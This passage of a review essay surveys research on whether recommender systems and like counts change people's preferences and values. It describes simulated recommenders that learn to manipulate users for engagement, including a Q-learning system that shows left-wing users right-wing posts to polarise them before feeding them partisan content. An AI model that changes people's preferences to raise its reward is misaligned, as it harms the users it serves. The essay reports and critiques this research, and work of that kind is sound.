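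Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The researchers programmed both effects, so some change was certain. But when they added population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Population-based training increased the change only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it in less accurate ones.

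The proposed remedy is to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from changes it has made. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news recommender. So a company that changes its training method but not its objective could create a new incentive for its software to change users.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead by design. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her actual interests affect what happens next although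 they aren't in the data, and recommendations may change them. A recommendation can therefore lead to reward by two routes:

- recommendation → recorded response → reward
- recommendation → user's interests → later responses → reward

Designers want the software to increase engagement by recommending things that suit the user's existing interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as increasing engagement by changing those interests. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect the user's interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

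Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with Q-learning in a simulation. The software made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and 10% for each of the other two kinds. Following research on polarisation, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans keener on their own side. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplied that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%.

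The strategy that the software learned for left-wing users had three phases:

1. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, though the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who was now much more likely to click on them.

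It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not target the centrist, because nothing it could show would change that user's tastes. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.2 (another invented figure). Four right-wing posts would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% maximum. The user would then click on an average of 19.9 of the 30 recommendations, made up of 0.4 of the four right-wing posts and 19.5 of the 26 left-wing posts that followed. An unchanged user shown 30 left-wing posts would click on an average of 12.

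Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful one. It did about as well as the learned strategy. It concerns them that the software kept learning to tamper when they think a safer strategy would have done about as well. But the crude rule may not have been much safer, because about three of its ten random picks would have come from the opposing side, which might have polarised a partisan user by accident.

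The study shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. The researchers built one into their simulation, so the study provides no evidence that one exists in real platforms. They also acknowledge that the simulation is far simpler than a real platform. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on this work, considers a designer who deliberately manipulates users' beliefs. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that this is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

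### Predicting a shift and penalising it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for a company to check, before releasing a recommender, whether it might change users' preferences. An induced preference shift is the part of a change in someone's preferences that the recommender causes.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item that the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The engagement value of the item is uₜ · xₜ, which is high when the two lists point in the same direction. The user chooses from a feed according to this rule:

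probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β x · u)

β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. Suppose the feed contains equal amounts of two kinds of item, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0. The user picks the better kind 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4.

A platform can see choices but not preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and the choice rule converts the estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick, which is then compared with the actual pick. By learning to predict choices, the network also learns preference dynamics, meaning how preferences change in response to a feed.

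The researchers test a new recommender on a simulated user. The recommender produces a feed, and the researchers draw the user's choice from the network's prediction. They add the feed and the choice to the user's history, then repeat the process. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how the new system would change people, without exposing anyone to it.

The forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a good change and instead list "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call a natural shift, is the change that would occur if a recommender chose items at random. (Whether an unforced change is a sound moral baseline is a separate question.) They measure how far a recommender takes users from a safe shift with this formula, where sₜ stands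 for the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift:

D = sum over t of E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

E is the average over possible outcomes. D measures how much better the chosen items suit the user's preferences after the recommender has changed them than the preferences the user would otherwise have had. In the simulation, preferences and items are points on a circle, and the engagement value is the cosine of the angle between them. If the system moves a user from 130° to 270° and shows them an item at 270°, the item's engagement value is 1 under the new preferences but −0.77 under the original ones, which adds 1.77 to D. Moving the same user to 80° and showing them an item at 80° adds only 0.36.

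Carroll and colleagues also put the safe shifts into the objective. A penalised system maximises

sum over t of E[xₜ · uₜ + a(xₜ · u₀) + b(xₜ · nₜ)]

where u₀ is the user's initial preferences, nₜ is the natural ones, and a and b are weights. The system therefore gets credit for items that would also have suited the user if it had never influenced them. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight.

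The simulated users started with preferences around 130°. The researchers made users' predictability, β, peak at 1 at 80° and at 4 at 270°, so users near 270° offered the most engagement. They took the rule for changing preferences from an economic theory in which people gradually adopt tastes they expect to be convenient. For example, it is convenient to like the kind of content you expect to fill your feed.

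With random recommendations, these users drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon system pulled them the other way and concentrated them in one region, and the myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. The first three rows of the table give the engagement value of the items users chose, judged by different preferences. The values of D follow by subtraction.

| | Long-horizon | Myopic | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
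| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged by current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.01 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Total** | **6.33** | **9.69** | **12.90** | **16.05** |
| D from initial preferences | 7.57 | 3.72 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| D from natural preferences | 8.58 | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

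The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with items that the original users would have found worthless. The myopic system moved users about half as far from either baseline. The penalised long-horizon system scored best on the total, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that total. Its items suited users' initial preferences even better than their current ones, which is why one value of D is negative.

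The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is a drop of 30%, which few companies would accept willingly. A smaller penalty might reduce engagement less, though they don't report one.

These results assume that the company knows exactly how users' preferences change. When the researchers trained and evaluated the systems with their neural network instead, the penalised system still scored higher, but the network overestimated the total for the ordinary long-horizon system, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could therefore trust the method more for ranking two recommenders than for estimating how much harm either would do.

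Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues designed a world in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that real settings may differ. Their method requires a correct rule for how people choose, and they expect real users' preferences to change in more complicated ways. They also note that "preferences" in the model are whatever explains the next choice and can't capture what someone wants in the long term. The model therefore shows preference shifts and not value drift, because a simulated user who moves from 130° to 270° starts picking different items but has no values that could change.

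### Seeking a change and causing one by accident

All of this evidence comes from simulations. In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff asked for more direct evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. People are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like.

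Freitas-Groff also argued that changing a preference takes prolonged exposure. To turn someone into a partisan, the software would have to recommend partisan videos over and over. The clicks on those videos would then affect its score far more than any later change in the viewer would. Recommendations can also show people what exists without changing what they want. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and watches all of it may have had a taste for such videos all along.

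The replies to the post didn't produce the missing evidence. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which shows that such methods were in use but not that they changed what users wanted. A year later Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

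Another reply was that feeds may contain so much extreme content simply because people click on it. A system that showed people whatever got the most clicks would serve extreme posts even if they had no effect on anyone's views. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry, partisan tweets, which fits this explanation and Russell's equally well.

Users can still change under the simpler explanation. Suppose the woman in the worked example started with a 35% chance of clicking on partisan posts instead of 25%. A myopic system would choose partisan posts from the start, because 0.35 is more than 0.30, and she would end up at 60%, just as if the system had planned the change. Even if her chance started at 25%, two partisan posts shown by chance would raise that to 35%, and from then on the myopic system would show her only partisan posts.

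Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting distinguishes the cases by asking whether the system would still choose the same posts if recommendations had no effect on the user's tastes. If she starts at 35%, it would, so the change in her tastes is a by-product. If she starts at 25% and the system plans ten posts ahead, it would switch to hobby posts, so it was choosing partisan posts because they would change her tastes. The test doesn't depend on whether software has intentions, a question that several of the replies did not resolve.

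Whether a system seeks to change users' preferences or changes them by accident may matter little to the users, but it affects how the change can be prevented. Shortening the system's planning horizon can remove its reason to seek a change, but it doesn't prevent accidental ones. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic system still changed users' preferences substantially. A penalty on the change itself covers both cases, provided that someone can measure the change.

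Freitas-Groff proposed giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. That would show whether recommenders change people, but not whether they do so because the change raises later engagement. To test this, a platform could give similar groups of users two versions of the same system, one optimised for immediate engagement and the other for engagement over a longer period, then compare the users' choices in an identical feed.

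### How far ahead platforms look

The answer matters more if real systems plan ahead, and companies are trying to make them do so. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who all agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. Companies mostly estimate these outcomes by extrapolating from experiments that last between three days and three months.

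*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images, ranks recommendations to increase return visits. Return visits are hard to trace to any one recommendation, and full reinforcement learning would need huge amounts of data and a separate design for each part of the site. Pinterest instead looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later returns, and trained its models to predict that behaviour.

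The result is a score like X's, with extra terms for what happens after the immediate response. One term rewards images that lead to further saves, downloads or screenshots later in the visit. Another penalises images that people open and leave within one second for regular users, or half a second for others. The engineers choose the weights so that immediate engagement stays level while measures of retention improve. In a test lasting three to four weeks, rewarding images that led to downloads and screenshots raised the number of visits with a meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

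This makes the system optimise over a longer period, but that period is still mostly a single visit or day. Within it, the system could favour images that make users easier to please. The models learn from what users did after seeing an image, which doesn't show whether the image suited those users or changed them.

Pinterest also rewards recommendations that broaden people's interests. Its software groups each user's past activity into clusters and counts an image as new if it isn't similar to any of them. Engagement with a new image gets double weight in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%, and saves in the home feed rose by 0.42%.

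One company deliberately encourages new interests because it has found that people with more interests tend to return. From Russell's argument, one would expect a company to influence users' interests, but not to broaden them, since people with broader interests are presumably harder to predict. Similarly, according to Sigerson and colleagues, more people watched at least one video a day after YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page, and the effect grew over more than four months. Neither company has shown that preferences changed, since users may have discovered things they would always have liked.

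Maximising engagement over a long horizon can also discourage low-quality content. The workshop's participants thought it rare for an effect to be positive in the short run and negative in the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But the participants named content quality as one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality rules from a group of users' feeds, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

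These reversals happen because people can leave, which the simulations don't capture. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users always receive 30 recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues' users must always choose something. In Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, users can drift away, but this helps the system if the remaining users are easier to predict. A real company loses money when people leave, so optimising over a longer horizon rewards its software for keeping users satisfied as well as for changing them. No published study has measured which incentive is stronger.

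Platforms learn through experiments as well as through individual models. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Testing many versions and keeping the winners resembles the population-based training that led myopic learners to cooperate with their future selves. A company could therefore select for ranking rules that change users even if every model it tested was myopic. This selection is limited because most experiments are short. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Most tests would end before they captured much of the gain from a rule that slowly made people easier to please, or much of the loss from one that slowly drove them away.

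## Can a visible score become what a person wants?

A visible score, such as a like count, shows people how well their posts did, and this may change why they post. Someone who joins Instagram to share photographs with friends may end up caring more about likes than about the friends.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) explains how a visible score could become what a person wants and why that would be a loss. Psychologists have separately shown that likes affect how often people post and what they post. Their findings fit Nguyen's account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which people want the same things as before and have learned a better way to get them.

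### How a number can replace a value

Nguyen tells the story of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends had Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that the step count was simply clearer than anything competing with it, and that the friends never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

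Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The person's surroundings offer an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. The person adopts this version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

The change can be gradual. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, then realised years later that they had forgotten that goal.

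People are tempted to adopt the number partly because it makes private decisions easier. It is hard to know whether you are becoming wiser or a better friend, and harder to weigh one against the other, but anyone can tell that 9,000 steps is more than 8,000. Nguyen adds that people tend to believe ideas that are easy to take in, so a clear ranking can seem more credible than a vague feeling that a place would suit you.

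A number also makes decisions easier to justify to other people. In one of Nguyen's examples, you might struggle to explain why you love rock climbing but never liked running. Someone who climbs to reach a higher grade can easily explain why they do it. If a whole group adopts the same measure, its members can understand and compare one another's achievements with almost no effort.

The measures that spread this way tend to leave a lot out. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each large enough to support an average family. A hide's size depended on the soil and the weather, so only local people could say how much land made one. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but the number of acres doesn't show how many people the land will feed. Likes are similar, because software can count them across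 a whole platform but can't count how many readers were still thinking about a post a week later.

Capture doesn't always alter what people say they value. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say the point of the job is truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citations and writes more articles like the most cited ones. Nguyen calls this "application capture". A questionnaire such as Schwartz's might miss this kind of value drift, since the academic could give the same answers as before.

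### Twitter as a game with points

Nguyen's 2021 essay *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* treats likes, retweets and follower counts as points in a game. People who play a real game adopt its goal for an hour or two and then drop it. While they play, they know exactly what to do and how well they are doing. Nguyen considers this a relief from ordinary life, where goals are vague and often conflict. Twitter's points provide the same relief, but conversation already has purposes, such as finding things out, persuading people and making friends. To enjoy the points, users have to care about them at least for a while, and they may neglect those purposes.

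Users could respond to the points in several ways. Some might play for likes and forget about them when they close the app. Their lasting values wouldn't change, though they would mislead readers who took their posts as sincere. Others might use the score only as information, for instance to judge the size of their audience. Value capture occurs only when users internalise the score, so that it changes their long-term goals for communication. Nguyen stresses that Twitter's design encourages this but doesn't force it on anyone.

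A defender of likes could reply that they already reflect everyone's values. People like posts for all sorts of reasons, so a post with many likes has presumably done well by many different standards. Nguyen has three answers:

- A like is a quick reaction. Readers who come to appreciate a difficult post two weeks later rarely go back to like it, so authors who chase likes will favour posts that please at once.
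- Likes record how many people approved, not how much the post meant to them. Nguyen sometimes says things in class that will probably reach only one or two students, and thinks this worthwhile. On Twitter, such a remark might get one or two likes. Rotten Tomatoes, a website that reports the percentage of critics who liked a film, has the same bias. A film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100%, while one that half of them find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50%.
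- If everyone aims for likes, everyone has the same goal. Even a perfect measure of the audience's varied values would leave authors less varied than before, because they would all be trying to please the same crowd.

Some people join Twitter already wanting to be popular, so their values may change little. Nguyen thinks Twitter can still change what they mean by popularity, perhaps from the affection of a few colleagues to a follower count.

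### Is a ready-made value worse than your own?

Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that people lose the chance to fit their values to their own lives. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to care about by trial. They adopt a goal, live with it for a while, notice whether they feel engaged or bored, and then adjust it. When Nguyen took up climbing, the obvious goal was to climb harder routes, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant routes and climbing them as delicately as he could, and started coming home restored and happy.

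Users can't adjust a like count in this way, for example by telling Twitter to count only likes from people who read the whole thread, or to give extra points for changing someone's mind. Nguyen compares adopting such a metric to accepting the licence agreement on a phone, which the user must accept or reject as a whole.

One reply is that people often choose these metrics freely. They buy a Fitbit because they know it will make them walk more, and they may want its step count to change what they value. Metrics can also help people act on values they already hold. Someone who has meant to learn Spanish for ten years may finally do it because of the points in Duolingo. On this view, the metric increases a person's control over their life.

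Nguyen accepts that capture can be voluntary and is sometimes worth it. The argument about fit still applies in those cases, because choosing a badly fitting goal doesn't make it fit any better. He is undecided about whether losing control of one's values is also bad in itself. He also doesn't object to using a metric as a stand-in for something richer, provided that the user checks from time to time whether it is still helping. For example, someone who counts steps but switches to swimming when they notice their knees hurt has not been captured.

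Another reply is that shared metrics let strangers work together. Millions of people can't cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates without targets that all of them understand. Nguyen agrees, and describes, with some details changed, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The group settled on targets for the number and diversity of staff because it could track them for years. It left out creativity, which he also wanted, because nobody could measure it. He concludes that people should keep different values at different scales, using shared targets for shared projects without letting them take over the rest of life. Likes and follower counts can help people coordinate, since a stranger can see at a glance whether an account has an audience, but they would still do this if nobody wanted followers for their own sake.

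People also get most of their values from parents, friends and the culture around them. Nguyen answers that they usually go on to adapt these values. A friend taught him to love jazz, and would have been disappointed if ten years later he still loved it in exactly the way she did.

A weakness of the argument is that capture should often correct itself if people can tell when a goal makes them miserable, as Nguyen could with climbing. It would last only if the pleasure of scoring hid the harm, or if people had no practical way to use the platform without the score. Nguyen thinks Twitter meets both conditions, because its numbers are rewarding, always in view and built into the software. But his essays provide no evidence about social media, so they don't show how many users are unable to correct course.

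### Telling a new value from a new strategy

Nguyen discusses a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who looked at what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools. Schools had pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities. A school that stuck to a mission the ranking didn't count would drop several places and lose donations and applicants, so most schools changed course. Nguyen points out that administrators could have done this without any change in their values. Many applicants, by contrast, seemed to want to attend the highest-ranked school that would take them and to consider nothing else. Nguyen counts the applicants as a clear case of value capture, though he concedes that some were just responding to employers, who also care about rankings.

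The same ambiguity affects any study in which people pursue likes. Suppose a potter starts posting more blue bowls because they get the most likes. She may want likes because they help her to sell pots, or she may have come to want them for themselves. Her posts would look the same either way, but if likes stopped helping her to sell pots, she would keep pursuing them only in the second case.

| What happens | If she wants likes in order to sell pots | If she wants likes for themselves |
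| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes stop leading to sales | She stops chasing them | She carries on |
| A gallery offers steady sales but no online audience | She accepts | She hesitates or refuses |
| The bowl she is proudest of gets few likes | She is still proud of it | She decides it wasn't very good |

The last row tests for application capture. The potter might say throughout that she cares about making good pots, while using the like count to decide which pots are good.

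Scores can also motivate people who reject them. Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed on leaderboards, and they worked faster but got injured more often. Nguyen reports that the workers called the system the "electronic whip" and hated it but couldn't help being motivated by it. A study that measured only their speed would not have shown that they had neither adopted a new value nor chosen a strategy.

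### Likes and the pace of posting

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tests the popular idea that social media works like a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a lever for food. Animals press faster when food comes at a higher rate. The researchers asked whether people similarly post sooner when likes come at a higher rate.

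Their model treats each post as a decision about how long to wait before the next one. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and this cost falls as the wait, τ, gets longer. But waiting also has a cost, because the user misses the likes that another post would have brought. In the simplest version of the theory, the total cost is

C/τ + R × τ

where C is how much the person minds the effort and R is the average rate of reward. The total is lowest when

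τ = √(C/R)

so if likes start to come in four times as fast, the best wait is half as long. Users in the model don't work this out. After each post, they compare the likes they got, minus the costs, with what they had come to expect, and they adjust their pace a little.

The researchers fitted this model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For around 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained when they posted better than one in which likes made no difference. The average gap between Instagram posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

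These records can't show that likes caused the change. Someone on holiday may take better photographs, which attract more likes, and also post more of them. The researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes, so likes affect how often people post.

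But the model can't show that people's values have changed, because it assumes that they haven't. In reinforcement learning, the learner finds out how to get more reward, while what counts as a reward stays fixed. A rat that presses a lever faster hasn't come to value food more. Lindström and colleagues did find one difference in how much likes were worth to people, and it doesn't suggest a growing obsession. Instagram users with more followers seemed to get less out of each additional like. (They may have got used to likes, or they may have been different from the start.)

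Some posting may not depend on likes at all. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, using models that allowed for habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at the usual pace whatever the response. Models that combined reward learning and habit fitted the data better than models of reward learning alone, including the one Lindström and colleagues had used. People who posted more often relied more on habit, while younger people and women adjusted their posting more in response to likes. Someone who posts thirty times a day therefore doesn't necessarily want likes very much, and may barely respond to them.

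People also differ in how strongly likes affect them. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets. They measured whether people posted more on days after their posts had received more likes, and whether this pattern was stronger in people with depression. One dataset compared 1,045 people who had tweeted about a diagnosis with 5,001 random users. The other two used survey answers about depression from 601 and 1,089 people.

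In all three datasets, likes encouraged people to post more strongly the more depressed they were, but the differences were small, with standardised effects between 0.008 and 0.026. The average effect of likes was less consistent. In the third dataset, people on average posted slightly less after a day with more likes, perhaps because these users got few likes in general.

Mirea and colleagues suggest that likes may matter more to people with depression, perhaps because they get less approval offline or look for more reassurance. That would be a difference in what people want. But the researchers measured depression only once, so they can't tell whether being depressed makes people care more about likes or caring so much about likes makes people depressed. Neither explanation would show that Twitter had made likes matter more.

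### Outrage that gets rewarded

Likes might also change what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked whether Twitter users express more moral outrage after others reward them for it. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

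Brady and colleagues found that when the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the response to their other tweets. The effect is tiny for one person on one day, since someone who normally wrote ten outraged tweets would write about 10.2 or 10.3. They argue that it could add up over time, or be larger for politicians whose likes can jump far more than twofold. But they found a weaker effect among people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that it levels off.

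People also seem to copy those around them. Users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes influenced them less. Brady and colleagues think these users could see what was normal without learning it from likes. However, people who are often outraged may also choose to follow more extreme accounts.

Two experiments, with 120 people each, tested cause and effect. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. For one group, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, while for the other all were neutral. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, and saw how many likes the chosen tweet got. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often over time. The group that had seen outrage in the feed favoured it from the first choice.

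In the second experiment, the group with the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. Participants evidently learned to choose whichever kind of tweet got more likes. The researchers had told them to get as many likes as they could and had given them an incentive to do so. The experiments therefore show how readily people learn to get likes, but the wish for likes came from the instructions.

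The records of real tweets are more compatible with a change in values, because nobody told those users to chase likes. A woman whose angriest tweets do best might gradually start to care more about punishing wrongdoers. Or she might feel no angrier than before but have learned that anger gets attention. Brady and colleagues couldn't distinguish these two possibilities because they measured only what people wrote, not what they felt.

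Other research suggests caution about inferring feelings from tweets. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people reported feeling less outraged while tweeting than readers of their tweets supposed. Some real outrage may still be involved. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (2024), people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter than when they hadn't. That could be a passing reaction to the news, and it isn't evidence about likes in particular.

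### What artists say about their likes

Interviews can reveal more about people's reasons than posting records can. In *Living With Everyday Evaluations on Social Media Platforms*, Hallinan and Brubaker (2021) interviewed 25 artists who share their work on Instagram, for 45 minutes to two hours each. Art was the main career for six of them and a source of extra income for 12.

Many of the artists said numbers don't matter but followed them closely. They expected their likes to rise over time, or at least hold steady, and looked for explanations when the numbers fell. A painter called Zuzu described seeing one picture get fewer likes than another, wondering what had gone wrong, and then telling herself to "stop tripping over numbers". The multimedia artist Emma Rose noticed that photographs of textile art consistently got fewer likes and comments than illustrations, and later focused only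 on illustration.

Rose's decision may be value capture. If Rose came to think less of the textiles because they got fewer likes, then the score changed how Rose judged art. But an artist who enjoys making both kinds of work and wants an audience could sensibly choose the kind that people respond to, just as a musician might play more of the songs that get people dancing. Hallinan and Brubaker don't report which of these happened.

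Artists on Instagram have a practical reason to care about likes, because posts with more likes reach more people. Even someone who only wants to meet other artists has to be visible to them. Some of the artists used likes strategically, for example by liking many of another person's posts in a row to get noticed. In some cases the goal was an ordinary one, such as friendship or making a living.

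There are also signs that the artists hadn't fully adopted the number of likes as their goal. They valued a like from an artist they admired above one from a friend, and a like from a random account least of all. Some gave likes to small accounts that seemed to need encouragement, even when they didn't much care for the art. People who adapt a measure to their own purposes don't meet Nguyen's third condition, which is that they adopt it unaltered.

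On the other hand, many of the artists assumed that a post with a lot of likes must be good. When a talented artist got few likes or a poor one got many, the interviewees put it down to luck or mysterious tactics and kept the assumption. This is close to application capture. Hallinan and Brubaker conclude that Instagram's design crowds out other ways of valuing art. Their interviews support the claim that artists feel this pressure, but they spoke to each artist only once, so they couldn't compare what the artists cared about before and after joining.

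### How publishers and parties responded to Facebook

Organisations respond to metrics too. After Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, publishers and political parties could see from their own comment and share counts which posts had started to do well.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, used leaked company documents to describe how publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while posts about self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content or see their work do poorly. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had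 gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in other European countries also said they had become more negative, and some worried about the effect on democracy.

People who complain that a metric makes them produce bad work haven't come to value what it measures. Like the law school administrators, they changed their strategy to keep their audience. The parties also had a motive to blame Facebook for attacks they might have made anyway, and their estimates of their own behaviour may be rough.

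According to the documents, parties also told Facebook that the change was leading them into more extreme policy positions, not just harsher posts. Nguyen argues that groups as well as individuals can undergo value capture. An organisation might do so without any of its members changing their minds. If a party rewards the staff who get the most comments, it may promote people who enjoy conflict, and in time their priorities may become the party's, though the reports don't show that this happened.

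### Hiding the count

If a visible score changes what people want, hiding it should weaken the effect. Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in Canada in the spring of 2019 and extended the trial to six more countries that July. Users in the trial could no longer see how many likes other people's posts had, but they could still check the count on their own posts.

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (2021), by Georgia Wells, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman, is another Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents. It describes a presentation in which employees told Mark Zuckerberg that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being when the counts were hidden. Instagram made hiding the counts optional in 2021. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said that the change had much less effect than the company expected on how people felt and how much they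 used the app.

This is some evidence against the idea that public like counts do great harm to the average user, but it is a poor test of value capture. The company measured well-being and use, not what people valued, and a person who had come to value likes above all else could still be happy. The trial also reduced comparison with others but let people see the scores on their own posts, so the potter could still have used hers to decide which bowls were good.

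Hallinan and Brubaker also point out that hiding the number doesn't break the link between likes and visibility. Posts with more likes would still reach more people, so anyone who wanted an audience would still have reason to seek likes. A better trial would also hide the counts from the people who posted and stop likes from affecting how far posts spread, so that chasing likes no longer served any other purpose. After several months, the researchers could ask artists which of their pieces they were proudest of, and see whether someone like Emma Rose had gone back to textiles.

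## Do people's views change when their feed is changed?

Instagram's trial hid a number without changing the feed, but researchers have more often changed the feed itself. They typically give a random group of users a different ranking for a few weeks or months, then compare that group's political views with those of users whose feeds stayed the same. The first large studies, published in 2023, found no effect. Later studies have found small effects, and one suggests that the early studies tested a narrower question than many people assumed.

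### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In 2020 Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the US presidential election. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had limited the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

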